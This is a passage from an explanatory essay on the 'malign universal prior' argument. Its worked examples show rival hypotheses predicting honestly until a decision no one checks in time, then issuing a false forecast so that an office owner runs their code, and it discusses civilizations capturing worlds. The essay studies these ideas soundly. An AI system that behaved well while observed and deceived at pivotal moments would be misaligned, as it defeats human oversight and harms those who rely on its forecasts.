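A trillion copies need a trillion different addresses, and telling them apart takes about 40 bits, since $2^{40}$ is about 1.1 trillion. Suppose that naming a planet-sized place takes 100 bits in either universe. If the civilization runs all its simulations in computers on one planet, each simulation needs 100 bits for the planet and 40 more for its place there:

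$$2^{40} \times 2^{-(100+40)} = 2^{-100}$$

Together, the simulated planets have exactly the same total weight in the prior as one real planet. Running a trillion more would make the address needed to locate each one a bit longer and reduce its weight, leaving the total unchanged.

Dai avoids this by making each copy a full-scale physical reconstruction. A trillion of those fill a trillion planet-sized places, each with a 100-bit address, and jointly weigh $2^{-60}$, a trillion times the weight of the original. The advantage comes from occupying more of the places that a short address can name. One copy of the data at a 60-bit address would weigh as much as the trillion reconstructions, so a civilization that understood the prior would probably focus on conspicuous places. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, a commenter denies that a civilization with a trillion simulations gets a trillion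 times the weight of one with a single simulation. The commenter is right about simulations packed into a computer, but not about Dai's reconstructions.

Simulators also have to choose the predictor's planet to copy. Dai's argument addresses this, but his formula for a single simulation leaves the answer out. Suppose there are a billion worlds like the predictor's, all with the same weight, and each produces a civilization that copies planets at random from the whole group. Any particular planet has a one-in-a-billion chance of being chosen each time, but a billion civilizations are choosing, so on average each planet gets as many copies as one civilization makes. The small chance of being chosen cancels out because the number of simulators grows with the number of targets.

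The average depends on how many civilizations take part. If one civilization in a thousand makes a trillion full-scale copies, there are about a billion copies for each real planet, and the copies outweigh the real planets by 30 bits. If the same civilizations run their simulations on planet-sized computers, the real planets outweigh the simulations by ten bits. Dai's conclusion therefore depends on how the civilizations build their simulations, and on how many of the simulations are of planets where someone is about to make an important decision. The calculation comes close to an ordinary count of simulated observers, which doesn't need a universal prior.

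### Rivals with opposed aims

If many civilizations try to influence the same forecast, they probably don't all want the same thing. Xu considers the objection that about as many would push any decision one way as the other, so their efforts would cancel out, and that they wouldn't bother trying because they could work this out in advance. A commenter on his post expects that any attempt would more likely lead to an intergalactic war over what to output.

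Equal and opposite rivals don't restore the honest forecast, however. Suppose the rivals together have 1,024 times the weight of the honest hypothesis, which predicts a 0. If half of the rivals' weight favors 1 and half favors 0, the forecast for 1 is

$$\frac{512}{1{,}025} \approx 50\%$$

Without the rivals, the forecast probability would be near zero. The rivals have kept each other from succeeding, but they have also made the forecast uninformative. Someone who acts only on confident forecasts would do nothing, and someone who acts on any probability above 40% would act when they shouldn't.

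With more than two options, disagreement among the rivals can protect the honest hypothesis. In the office example, the forecast is of a piece of code, and rivals could want thousands of different programs. If they divide their weight equally among 2,048 programs, each has half the weight of the honest one. An owner who runs the most likely program then gets the right code, although the forecast gives it a probability of only about 0.1%. If she drew a program at random according to the forecast, she would almost certainly run one that a rival chose.

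Dai doesn't expect the influences to cancel neatly either. In his scenario, the inhabitants of Predictoria should expect constant departures from their normal physics, perhaps in many directions, and they have good reason to study how these are distributed before assuming they balance. This applies to a predictor that can reason about its simulators, but the camera's owner sees only the mixture.

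Xu's main reply is that one simple world probably has most of the influence on any version of the prior, because weight falls exponentially with program length. A world ten bits simpler than its nearest competitor has 1,024 times the weight, but the number of programs also grows exponentially with length, so this doesn't show that the simplest world outweighs all the others together. If one in a million programs in the 512-to-1,023 range described a suitable world, those worlds would together weigh about $2^{-27}$, compared with $2^{-128}$ for Xu's 16-byte world. His reply works if suitable worlds are much rarer than that among long programs, or if most of the long programs are padded versions of the same simple world, whose inhabitants would all want the same thing.

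He also suggests that different civilizations care about different decisions. Perhaps only one world is both simple enough to matter and home to a civilization that cares about this particular choice of code. This would prevent conflict but also leave fewer rivals at each target.

Even if 100 equally influential worlds disagree about a decision, Xu thinks each could act with a probability of 1%, which gives each an expected 1/100 of the resources. He doesn't expect them to break the arrangement, for the same reasons that motivate functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. But randomizing independently doesn't prevent conflict in an exact universal prior, which adds up all the random outcomes. Each of the 100 preferences still has 1% of the weight behind attempts to influence the decision, and the total weight behind those attempts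 falls to 1/100 of what it was.

A shared lottery would work better. All the civilizations could use the same digits of pi to choose one winner for each decision, and write whatever the winner wants. They would all favor the same code, and over many decisions each would get its way about 1% of the time. But they would have to know who was taking part and settle on the same digits without communicating. Xu mentions a more general possibility, acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate make deals by working out what the others would agree to. If such trade were easy, opposed aims would hardly reduce the rivals' influence.

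Xu's other fallback is that the argument needs only one suitable world. Even if every complicated civilization lost interest or became deadlocked with its neighbors, a simple one could still act alone. But that world would still have to divide its weight among its targets. In the camera example, it leads only if g is above 550 and no honest search can define importance in fewer than 550 bits.

Finally, Xu imagines a civilization that takes over a world by influencing its decisions and then uses that world to influence the prior again. He points out that capturing additional worlds adds little to a simple world's weight, and says that the cumulative effect could be quite strong or amount to nothing. One captured world of 2,000 bits adds practically nothing to a world of 300 bits. In the toy count, though, the complex worlds with an important camera jointly weigh $2^{-117}$, so capturing all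 of them would increase the weight under the civilization's control by 183 bits. The civilization would already need to be ahead in those worlds to capture them, so this process could only enlarge an existing lead.

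## What observed data can and cannot rule out

The weights compared so far are the hypotheses' starting weights. A rival must also keep its weight as the camera records more data. This requirement helps the universal prior, which is guaranteed to make only a limited number of errors in any computable world.

### The error bound

Suppose the world is deterministic and a program of K bits prints the camera's whole record. That program alone contributes $2^{-K}$ to M(x), however long the record gets, so M(x) can never fall below $2^{-K}$. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the bits that actually appeared:

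$$2^{-K} \le M(x_1x_2\ldots x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} M(x_t \mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})$$

The predictor makes an error whenever it gives the true next bit a probability below 1/2. Each error multiplies M(x) by less than 1/2, and no bit multiplies it by more than 1, so after m errors M(x) is below $2^{-m}$. But M(x) is always at least $2^{-K}$, so the predictor makes at most K errors. In the camera example, the honest hypothesis is 2,600 bits long, so the predictor makes at most 2,600 errors over the camera's lifetime.

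Confident errors use up the allowance faster. If the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability of 99%, M(x) falls by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits, so it can make at most 391 such errors. Rathmanner and Hutter give a related limit for deterministic worlds, where the probabilities that the predictor ever gives to wrong bits add up to at most K ln 2, which is about 1,802 for the camera.

If the camera has a noisy pixel, even a forecaster who knew the true odds would keep making some wrong guesses forever. Solomonoff's 1978 result covers such worlds by bounding the total expected squared difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the predictor makes finitely many errors in a computable world if a forecaster who knows the true odds does.

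All these limits apply to the total error, so they don't determine when the errors happen. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) note in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that a prior this general allows no useful statement about accuracy at a particular moment. By contrast, for n independent draws from one source, the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

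### A rival with a 50-bit lead

Take a rival of 2,550 bits, which leads the honest hypothesis by 50, and ignore all other hypotheses. The weights develop like this:

| Point in the record | Rival's weight | Honest hypothesis's weight | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | $2^{-2550}$ | $2^{-2600}$ | about $2^{-50}$ |
| After 1,000 bits that both predicted | $2^{-2550}$ | $2^{-2600}$ | about $2^{-50}$ |
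| After a billion such bits | $2^{-2550}$ | $2^{-2600}$ | about $2^{-50}$ |
| After the camera records a 0 where the rival predicted a 1 | 0 | $2^{-2600}$ | 1 |

Both programs give every bit of the shared record a probability of 1, so the record multiplies both weights by 1. Just before the last row, the predictor gives the 0 a probability of about one in a million billion. The 0 then appears, which permanently rules out the rival program.

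The error bound applies from any point in the record onward. Let s be the honest hypothesis's current share of the probability. This hypothesis predicts the entire true future, so the predictor gives that future a probability of at least s and can make at most $\log_2(1/s)$ more errors, which is 50 here. The original bound was 2,600 bits. Once the record has eliminated everything except these two hypotheses, 2,550 of those bits have been used, and the remaining 50 are the rival's lead. One false prediction made with certainty uses all 50.

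The inhabitants could also make several false predictions by having each one depend on the machine's random input bits. Suppose they make a false prediction in all but 1/1,024 of the programs that contain them. The predictor then gives the false bit a probability of about 99.9%. When the camera records the other bit, the remaining programs still lead the honest hypothesis by 40 bits, down from 50. The inhabitants can do this five times before they lose their lead, and the predictor is at least 99.8% confident in the false bit each time.

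Chernov and colleagues prove a general limit on future errors. It depends on the number of bits needed to describe the true world given the record so far, plus the bits needed to describe the record's length. Their example is a camera-like source that repeats the same random-looking picture. At 512 by 512 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, the original bound allows more than six million errors. Once the predictor has seen the picture, the new bound allows only a small constant number, because the record contains everything needed to predict the rest. The improvement depends on the future resembling the past. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that if the history contains little information about what comes next, the bound stays almost as weak as it was at the start.

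### Wentworth's argument from the guarantee

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the guarantee undermines much of the case for manipulation. He answers Xu's no-free-lunch argument by pointing out that the guarantee holds in each computable world separately. With enough data, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any of these worlds, so inhabitants who concentrate on one world still lose their influence there if they use that influence. He concludes that malign influence must disappear if people give the predictor enough data before asking it for anything. He adds that nobody can know how much data is enough, because the amount depends on an uncomputable constant.

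He is right about lasting influence. But data rule out a rival hypothesis only when it predicts wrongly, and inhabitants waiting for the day of the engineers' code predict everything before that day correctly. Another billion bits of ordinary office footage would leave their 50-bit lead unchanged. The training data would be certain to rule them out only if they included that day, or something the inhabitants couldn't distinguish from it.

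Two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* had much the same disagreement. One relied on the error bound for a version of the predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. The other replied that a program with goals can wait arbitrarily long before making a false prediction, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound could rule this out. The first correctly pointed out that the bound limits the total error over all the data, not just the average error. The second answered that such programs make so few errors that they stay well below the limit. The camera example supports the second commenter, since the rival's one false prediction uses 50 bits of an allowance of 2,600, or about 2%.

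The guarantee also may not cover predictors that people could build. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, computable approximations of the universal prior do not always converge as data accumulate, even though the exact priors do.

### Decisions without feedback

Christiano replied to Wentworth that manipulation needs only two conditions. The predictor must get no feedback on some important decisions, and the simulated world's inhabitants must be able to recognize those decisions. They can then predict correctly everywhere else and lose nothing. He agrees that the problem is unimportant if the predictor gets feedback on every important decision and people then have time to recover from a catastrophe.

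In the office example, feedback arrives too late. The owner runs the forecast code today, and the camera records the engineers' real code a month from now. The rival then loses all its weight, but its code has already been running for a month and may have done everything its authors wanted. If the code lets them switch the camera off, the contradiction is never recorded.

Some forecasts are never checked because they concern options that nobody takes. Suppose the owner can run program A or program B, and she asks the predictor what the camera will record in each case. The rival correctly predicts an ordinary day if she runs B and falsely predicts a fire if she runs A. She runs B, the camera records an ordinary day, and the rival has made no observed error. The commenter who offered the $400 also mentions false predictions about options that nobody is likely to choose. The error bound allows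 any number of these, because it counts only errors on bits that the predictor later observes.

Wentworth agreed that feedback was a better description of the problem than the one in his review, but he wanted to define feedback more broadly. He thinks people need to be able to tell which decision is correct in every class of problems that the inhabitants could recognize. They could then build a training set in advance, and getting feedback while the predictor was in use would not matter much. A reply in the thread adds that people also have to find the relevant problems before the predictor encounters them. Even if they can judge any decision they look at, they may not survive the first catastrophic one, and many copies of a system might encounter the same problem at about the same time.

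Wentworth and Christiano agree on more than the review suggests. Both think that observed answers, but not unobserved ones, rule out malign hypotheses. They disagree about whether manipulation is a problem in its own right.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Wentworth's review also describes how the guarantee can fail even when the predictor learns every answer. The guarantee requires a computable world, and the universal prior isn't computable, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a world that contains a second exact predictor or to one that reacts to the first predictor's forecasts.

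In his clearest example, someone runs a copy of the predictor to find out what the original will forecast, then makes the opposite happen. The original is wrong every time, although coin flips would be right about half the time. This turns the earlier proof that no program can compute the prior into an experiment. It doesn't contradict the error bound. After m errors, M(x) is below $2^{-m}$, so no program of m bits or fewer prints the record. The errors never stop here because no program of any length prints the whole record.

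AIXI has the same difficulty, because its future data depend on its own actions. Wentworth also mentions Predict-O-Matic, a story about self-fulfilling prophecies. In the office, the forecast could fulfill itself if the engineers saw it. Suppose the rival's inhabitants write their own code, the owner shows it to the engineers, and they like it enough to adopt it. A month later, the camera records exactly what the rival predicted. The rival keeps its whole lead, and any hypothesis that predicted the engineers' original code loses all its weight.

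However, the failure of the guarantee doesn't by itself favor the rivals. A rival is also a program, so it can't compute an exact universal prior's forecasts any better than an honest program can. Suppose the owner has made 20 yes-or-no decisions that depended on forecasts, and each left a trace in the camera's record. An honest program can list the 20 outcomes by adding about 20 bits. The inhabitants of a rival world have to guess the same outcomes, which also adds 20 bits, so the difference between the two hypotheses stays the same.

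The error bound does change. After n such decisions, the shortest honest program takes about 2,600 + n bits, so the bound allows about 2,600 + n errors. It can no longer rule out errors on all n decisions, however large n is.

Wentworth concludes from this that the universal prior is malign only in environments with feedback loops or other agents. People already knew that Solomonoff induction handles such environments badly, and he expects the problem of malign hypotheses to go away on its own once there are better ways to handle those environments. Christiano doubts this. He thinks the same problem would arise with a reflective oracle, a device designed to let predictors reason about worlds that contain them. He also thinks a creature using mathematics to estimate features of the universal prior would be vulnerable even in a computable universe.

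Christiano seems right that the two problems are separate. In the example with programs A and B, nobody tests the false forecast, so the data cannot rule it out, and a better model of the predictor's place in the world would not supply the missing observation. Better methods could still help by removing the rivals' advantage in description length.

### How often do pivotal moments occur?

Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives another reason to expect that data will help. It is uncertain when the inhabitants of Adversaria will intervene, so the hypothesis that the predictor is in one of their simulations is a mixture of hypotheses, each with its own moment of intervention. Wyeth suggests that pivotal moments are ones with short descriptions, such as the first time anyone runs a program that a predictor wrote. A moment that takes many bits to describe gets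 little weight in the mixture.

Moments with short descriptions have to become rare. There are $2^{21} - 1$ strings of 20 bits or less, counting the empty one, and each describes at most one moment. So among the first $2^{30}$ moments, about a billion, the fraction with such a description is less than

$$\frac{2^{21}}{2^{30}} = \frac{1}{512}$$

Among the first $2^{40}$, it is less than one in 524,288. As more of these moments pass without an intervention, the predictor should gradually conclude that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth considers this fairly clear but doesn't think it answers the malign prior argument, because description length grows so slowly with time that fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for many years, especially around important moments.

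The rival loses its lead slowly. Suppose the inhabitants choose the number of the moment at random, with the probabilities that correspond to the Elias delta code used in the count of worlds. Numbers with 32 or more binary digits, which start at about two billion, have a total probability of exactly 1/32, so after two billion quiet moments the rival has lost only five bits of its 50-bit lead. Numbers with 64 or more digits have a total probability of 1/64, so the loss reaches six bits after about nine billion billion moments. The decline is even slower under a universal prior, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

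While they wait, though, the inhabitants have little effect on the forecast. An arbitrary number just above two billion takes 42 bits in this code, so the predictor assigns an intervention at that moment a probability of about $2^{-42}/2^{-5}$, or one in 137 billion. If the moment also had a 12-bit description, the probability would be about $2^{-12}/2^{-5}$, or 0.8%. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss the same effect without any inhabitants. After a long run of 1s, the universal prior assigns a 0 a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where n is the length of the run. A 0 is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are tiny. They point out that someone who had lost count of the observations would average over the possible values of n, which smooths out these peaks.

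Wei Dai suggests that simulators could keep the combined weight of their simulations from falling as Predictoria continues to observe normal physics. They would stop each simulation soon after intervening and use the computing power to start a new one, copied from a Predictoria that hasn't yet observed an intervention. In an exact universal prior, this can only delay the loss. Programs in which the intervention happens at different moments are different programs, and their weights add up to at most 1. The weight of the interventions still to come therefore shrinks toward zero, however the simulators arrange their restarts.

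The inhabitants could lose weight very slowly at first. If the owner will face exactly 1,024 decisions and the inhabitants divide their weight equally among them, they lose only one bit over the first 512. But only about a thousandth of their weight then departs from the truth at the first decision, so the forecast hardly changes. To push a forecast past even odds, they have to put more than half of all the remaining weight on it, and they lose that weight if the camera contradicts them.

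Wyeth counts how often pivotal moments occur, but the owner needs to know whether today is one of them. The day she runs the engineers' code may have an arbitrary date and still have a short description based on what happens that day.

### What a user could check

A user can first ask whether the camera will observe the answer before the decision becomes irreversible. If she can undo everything the code does within a month, she loses a month to a false forecast, and the observation rules out the rival that made it. If she can't, the observation comes too late to help her. Acting only on near-certain forecasts doesn't protect her, because a false forecast from a rival with a 50-bit lead will also look nearly certain.

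The owner would find it harder to check whether the inhabitants can tell a test from a real decision. She might test the predictor on 1,000 old screens whose code she already knows. Inhabitants who have calculated her world exactly will know these are tests, so they will answer them all correctly and keep their lead. She could make tests and decisions look alike by getting the forecast first, then drawing lots to decide whether to act on it or wait for the real screen. If she waits 99 times out of 100, a rival that makes a false prediction will usually lose its weight before she acts on that prediction. But this works only if the inhabitants can't calculate the draw, and in a deterministic world, a program that computes the camera's record can compute the draw too.

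The last thing to check is whether the forecast affects the outcome. If the engineers see the forecast, a match between it and the screen is weak evidence that it was honest. Hiding the forecast from them removes the most direct influence, but the owner's behavior might still reveal it.

A forecast of tomorrow's rain does well on all these points. The camera will record the sky within a day, rainy mornings are much alike, and the forecast doesn't change the weather. With the engineers' code, the answer comes a month late, the inhabitants know that the owner will run whatever they write, and running it may change what the engineers display.

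## Limits on computing power and on modelling the predictor

So far, the argument has assumed that the inhabitants have all the computing power they need and that the predictor can run any program. The fifth test is whether the argument holds without those assumptions. In 2024, nostalgebraist raised a problem that extra computing power can't solve. The inhabitants' plan requires them to work out what a user of the universal prior will do, but no program can compute that prior.

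### Which worlds can the inhabitants search?

In Christiano's argument, the inhabitants of a computable world search other worlds for people who make decisions with a universal prior. They can't simulate a world where somebody uses the exact prior, because that world isn't computable. If the other world is computable, people there can use only a computable substitute, and the argument has to connect that substitute with the exact prior.

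Nostalgebraist thinks this connection is missing. The inhabitants' writing affects the exact prior, because their program is one term in the sum. But they can't work out which changes would serve their goals, since that would require simulating someone who uses the exact prior. They can simulate someone who uses the substitute, but nobody has shown that their writing affects the substitute.

A practical substitute for the universal prior would probably leave out the inhabitants' program. A practical method has to give answers in finite time, so it must ignore programs that run for too long. Its designers would probably also favor the faster programs among the rest, so that if they have to shorten the list, they mostly drop slow ones. The substitute therefore gives slow programs less weight than the exact prior does. The inhabitants' program is slow because it has to compute whole galaxies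 that have nothing to do with the camera before it prints a useful bit.

A commenter denies that all good predictors favor fast programs, citing physics, whose theories would take enormously long to run. Physicists give these theories high probability but use approximations instead of running them exactly. The example therefore supports the commenter's point only for a predictor that can reason about a program without running it, like the Holy One in Kosoy's story.

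The inhabitants may also need to know less than nostalgebraist requires. In the office example, they have to know that the owner will run whatever code the forecast displays. They can learn this by studying her, without computing any probabilities in the prior.

### A world that simulates its own simulator

Suppose the owner uses a substitute that does run the rival program. The inhabitants simulate the office, which contains the predictor, which runs the rival program, which contains the inhabitants simulating the office, and so on without end. Each copy runs more slowly than the one around it, because the outer world has to compute many other things too.

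If one step of the inner copy takes 1,000 steps of the outer world, and the output rule first reads something at step $10^{12}$, the inhabitants see their copies reach that step only at step $10^{15}$ of the outer world. By then the reading is long past, and they can no longer influence it. For the same reason, they can never look up their next action in the simulation.

Nostalgebraist considers a way around this, in which the inhabitants infer what will happen instead of waiting for it. They could guess that the rule will return to a place it has already read. Deciding what to write there would be harder, because they would have to forecast the other world far beyond the point their simulation has reached.

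The difficulty is smaller when the camera's data hardly depend on the forecasts. To reproduce an ordinary day in the office, the inhabitants have to compute the light that reaches the camera, but they need the predictor's calculations only where an earlier forecast changed what the camera recorded. Another commenter adds that a practical predictor would do a limited amount of reasoning about the inhabitants' world instead of running it, and they could simulate that reasoning without simulating themselves.

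Nostalgebraist sees a more general idea behind both difficulties. If one candidate in a search understands the search well enough to steer it, the search seems unnecessary, since we could consult that candidate alone. Nostalgebraist therefore thinks the whole argument depends on a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the computing power needed to understand it well enough to control it. Nostalgebraist found no earlier discussion of whether this gap exists.

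### Reasoning instead of simulating

The same defender who cited physics thinks such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. Suppose a government recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. One of them can guess which signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, and what weaknesses the other nine have. This expert can then try to gain influence without building a copy of the government and copies of the other nine.

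Someone objects that the other nine can make the same guesses, so each expert has to reason about all ten. The defender answers that this is an ordinary game in which everyone moves at once, and some people play such games better than others. The example shows that influence doesn't always require simulation. But the experts need only a rough idea of one another, while the inhabitants have to reproduce the camera's record exactly.

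Another participant describes a group that has to find the volume of a pyramid. Each person has different measurements, and everyone knows which kinds of measurement the others have. A good geometer can work out who can find the exact volume, and what bounds the others can put on it, without modelling anyone's thoughts. This works because everyone is perfect at geometry, so there are no mistakes to predict. The participant speculates that civilizations could reason about each other in the same way, but knows of no proof.

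Although the prior is uncomputable and approximations from below have an unknown error, a computer can sample from the prior by running random programs. The person who raises this point concedes that samples don't provide conditional probabilities, such as the chance of the next bit after a long record. But the inhabitants could use samples alone to choose which data to imitate, by running random programs until one prints data that guide an important decision. This method would favor targets whose programs run quickly, so it would only roughly match the choice assumed in the camera example.

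### When a small error changes the answer

The defender also argues that theorists can treat the inhabitants' approximation as exact, because competent beings would make it a good one. Nostalgebraist answers with a distinction from applied mathematics between regular perturbation problems, where a small change to the equations makes a small change to the solution, and singular ones, where any change, however small, gives a different kind of solution.

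A standard textbook example is

$$\varepsilon x^2 + x - 1 = 0$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the only solution is x = 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, there are two solutions, about 0.999 and about −1,001. As $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, the second solution moves further away but doesn't disappear. Nostalgebraist's own example is the thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing. The layer takes up almost none of the space around the aircraft, but a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

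If the inhabitants could compute the exact prior, the prior they reason about would be the one that contains them, and there would be no further levels to consider. With an approximation, the programs inside it contain a coarser approximation, whose programs contain a coarser one still. The behavior at the top level depends on how this series continues. Nostalgebraist thinks the problem is probably singular but doesn't claim to know how the series behaves. We also can't assume that the error in the first approximation is tiny, since no single program approximates the prior as closely as we like.

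A toy calculation shows what would decide the matter. Suppose each level adds an error of 1%, and each level passes on r times the error of the level below it. The total error at the top is then

$$1\% \times (1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \ldots)$$

If r is 1/2, the total never exceeds 2%, and treating the approximation as exact does little harm. If r is 2, the total passes 100% at the seventh level. In the camera example, r is small when the forecasts barely affect what the camera sees, but it may be large once people act on every forecast.

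The defender agrees that this is the crux, and would accept that Christiano's argument fails if the problem were definitely singular, but thinks the problem probably isn't singular. The main evidence is chess programs. To choose a move, a program has to consider an opponent who is considering the program's replies, and so on. It can't follow this reasoning to the end, but it plays quite well even if it assumes that the players move at random beyond a certain depth, and it plays better with a better guess about the later moves. Similar methods usually find equilibria even in games where both players move at once, in which the mutual reasoning has no end.

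One wrong bit eliminates a rival program, so even a slightly inaccurate model of the predictor could ruin the inhabitants' plan. If they randomize their guesses, a rough model only reduces their weight in the prior. For example, if 20 bits depend on the forecast and the inhabitants can guess each with 90% confidence, all 20 guesses are right with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. This reduces their weight by about three bits, the same reduction as for an honest program with an equally good model of the predictor.

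### Do fixed points carry a message?

Reflective oracles, which Christiano has worked on, handle the loop more formally. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Does this program print a 1 with probability above one half?", even about programs that consult the device. Its answer must be correct unless the probability is exactly at the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

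Suppose a program asks this question about itself and then does the opposite, printing 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Let q be the probability of a yes, so the program prints a 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would always have to say yes, and the program would never print a 1. If 1 − q were below one half, the oracle would always say no, and the program would always print a 1. The only consistent possibility is

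$$1 - q = q = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Such a self-consistent set of probabilities is called a fixed point. The paradox disappears, but the answer is a coin flip.

One participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post concludes that a message sent through a universal prior in this setting would probably be noise too. The inhabitants' message depends on the oracle's answers, which depend in turn on the message. The fixed point is random if the inhabitants try to defy the oracle's predictions, while if they try to fulfill them, there are many fixed points and the theory doesn't determine which one occurs.

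The defender replies that fixed points can carry a lot of information. If the inhabitants have $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two are fixed points, then learning this reduces the uncertainty from 100 bits to one:

$$\log_2 2^{100} - \log_2 2 = 99 \text{ bits}$$

The sceptic answers that an oracle can narrow down the future only where its own answers make no difference. The defender points out that this isn't true of equilibria in general, since players' choices can depend on one another and still be predictable. The sceptic concedes this. Both want a formal model, but the sceptic expects it to be hard to build because the situation is so unrealistic.

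The defender is right about the amount of information, but the last bit could decide the outcome. If the two fixed points are "the owner runs the engineers' code" and "the owner runs the inhabitants' code", the 99 bits don't determine which one occurs. But if the inhabitants would write the same code whatever the oracle predicted, there is no loop and their message gets through. The noise result is therefore a much bigger problem for plans that react to the forecast than for a fixed plan. A prior over programs that can consult an oracle also differs from the universal prior, so results about one may not hold for the other.

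### Charging for running time

Whatever the inhabitants can compute, they need a predictor that gives weight to slow programs. The speed prior, as *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes it, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If program p runs for t(p) steps,

$$w(p) = \frac{2^{-\text{length}(p)}}{t(p)}, \qquad \text{cost in bits} = \text{length}(p) + \log_2 t(p)$$

Running for $10^{120}$ steps then costs

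$$\log_2 10^{120} = 120 \times 3.32 \approx 399 \text{ bits}$$

That is far more than the 50-bit lead the rival had in the last two sections. But the honest hypothesis also computes a universe. The comparison depends on the ratio of the two running times, so the penalty cancels if both programs run for $10^{120}$ steps.

Xu expects the penalty to fall more heavily on the rival, because its inhabitants first have to evolve, take control of their world, learn its physics and simulate other worlds. He adds that a world with very fast inhabitants might still win. A commenter on his post replies that limits on time and memory penalize every hypothesis, and doubts that worlds with goal-directed inhabitants suffer more than others. With invented running times, the camera example can go either way:

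| | Length | Steps | Time penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hypothesis | 2,600 | $10^{120}$ | 399 | 2,999 |
| Rival that simulates our whole universe | 2,550 | $10^{150}$ | 498 | 3,048 |
| Rival that computes only the office | 2,550 | $10^{120}$ | 399 | 2,949 |

In the second row, simulating each step of our universe takes $10^{30}$ steps of the rival's, which adds a penalty of about 100 bits and turns a 50-bit lead into a 50-bit deficit. In the third row, the inhabitants find shortcuts and compute only what affects the camera, so nearly all the running time goes to their own world and they keep their lead.

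An honest program could also take a shortcut by predicting office footage from statistical regularities, without computing a universe. If it is 300 bits longer than the honest hypothesis but runs for only $10^{15}$ steps, its total is about 2,950 bits, which is 49 fewer than the honest hypothesis and about the same as the faster rival. But it won't predict every pixel. If it loses one bit to the exact programs for every million recorded, it falls 400 bits behind after 400 million bits of footage, which an ordinary video camera can record within minutes. A penalty this mild therefore delays slow, exact programs but doesn't exclude them.

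A commenter on Xu's post proposes a much harsher penalty, a factor of $2^{-T}$ for a program that runs for T steps, and considers the problem solved. This removes the rival, since $10^{120}$ steps add a penalty of $10^{120}$ bits. It also removes the honest hypothesis and almost everything else worth learning. A program that contains an n-bit record has a total penalty of about 2n bits, n for its length and n for the steps it takes to print the record. Any other program needs a lower total to outweigh it, so it can take, on average, less than one extra step of computation for each recorded bit.

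The penalty also has to count computation done in advance. If it counts only the time spent on each prediction, a slow program can compute its predictions beforehand and store them in a table. Someone who raised this problem in a discussion of a proposed AI design estimated that the table adds only a few bits to the program, mostly to specify how many rounds of predictions it covers. A trillion-bit penalty would matter only if the number of rounds were so large that no program under a trillion bits could print it or anything greater.

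Even a well-designed penalty might favor programs that reason. According to another comment on the speed prior, the hypothesis with most of the weight will be one that does science to make good predictions. Such a program doesn't spend time simulating empty galaxies, but it has a goal, which might give it reasons to make false predictions.

### Cut-offs and the 800-bit limit

Limiting the length and running time of programs makes the predictor computable. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposes giving equal probability to every program of exactly N bits and keeping those that run for at most T steps. Shorter programs still get more weight because they can be padded to N bits in more ways. If some program within the limits predicts well, this predictor's extra errors add up to no more than that program's length in bits. The choice of machine matters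 only about as much as before. The commenter first took this to be AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, but another commenter points out that AIXI-tl searches for proofs that its policies are good, and that the proposal is closer to Schmidhuber's speed prior.

A time limit protects the camera's owner only if it is set at the right level. A limit of $T = 10^{130}$ steps excludes the slower rival in the table but keeps both the honest hypothesis and the faster rival. A limit of $10^{100}$ excludes all three. A critic in the thread thinks practical limits will usually exclude our own universe, because computing it is so inefficient. The remaining programs would then no longer resemble scientific theories, and the predictor would work only because it had searched so many programs that it found some good ones, perhaps including a more efficient predictor with a better prior.

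The proposer accepts any computable predictor that works, and notes that scientists rarely run their theories exactly either. The proposer also thinks a program that predicts using another predictor would almost never be the shortest. The critic disagrees, because a moderately complex world can easily take more bits to describe than a general method of learning about it. This is the same comparison as between the honest hypothesis and its rival, but without a simulated universe. The error bound doesn't settle the disagreement, because it still allows a well-timed false prediction. The proposer also concedes that on real hardware, a program might do more than print bits, and could try to interfere with the computer that runs it.

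How large could N be if a predictor really tried every program? A commenter on Xu's post makes a deliberately generous estimate. Let every atom in the universe check one program in each Planck time, about $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds, until the universe runs down in about $10^{110}$ years. There are roughly $10^{80}$ atoms and $10^{161}$ Planck times, so

$$10^{80} \times 10^{161} = 10^{241} \approx 2^{800}$$

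The search covers all programs up to about 800 bits long. (The commenter rounds the total up to $10^{250}$, which is closer to $2^{830}$.) Faster hardware hardly helps, because a millionfold speedup adds only 20 bits.

The honest hypothesis takes 2,600 bits, far too many for the search to reach. The rival's world and output rule take only 550, and if the inhabitants choose their target at random, the program needn't contain the choice. A limit on length alone would therefore exclude the honest hypothesis and admit the rival. But the estimate gives each program only one clock tick. If each one gets $10^{120}$ ticks, the search covers only $10^{121}$ programs, or about $2^{402}$, and can't reach the rival either. Xu's 128-bit world would still fit, although no atom could store it.

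This is a strong argument against anyone ever finding such a rival by trying programs one after another, but a weak one about predictors that find programs in other ways. For example, engineers train neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers by improving them a little at a time, without ever listing the alternatives.

### Fast programs that run slower ones

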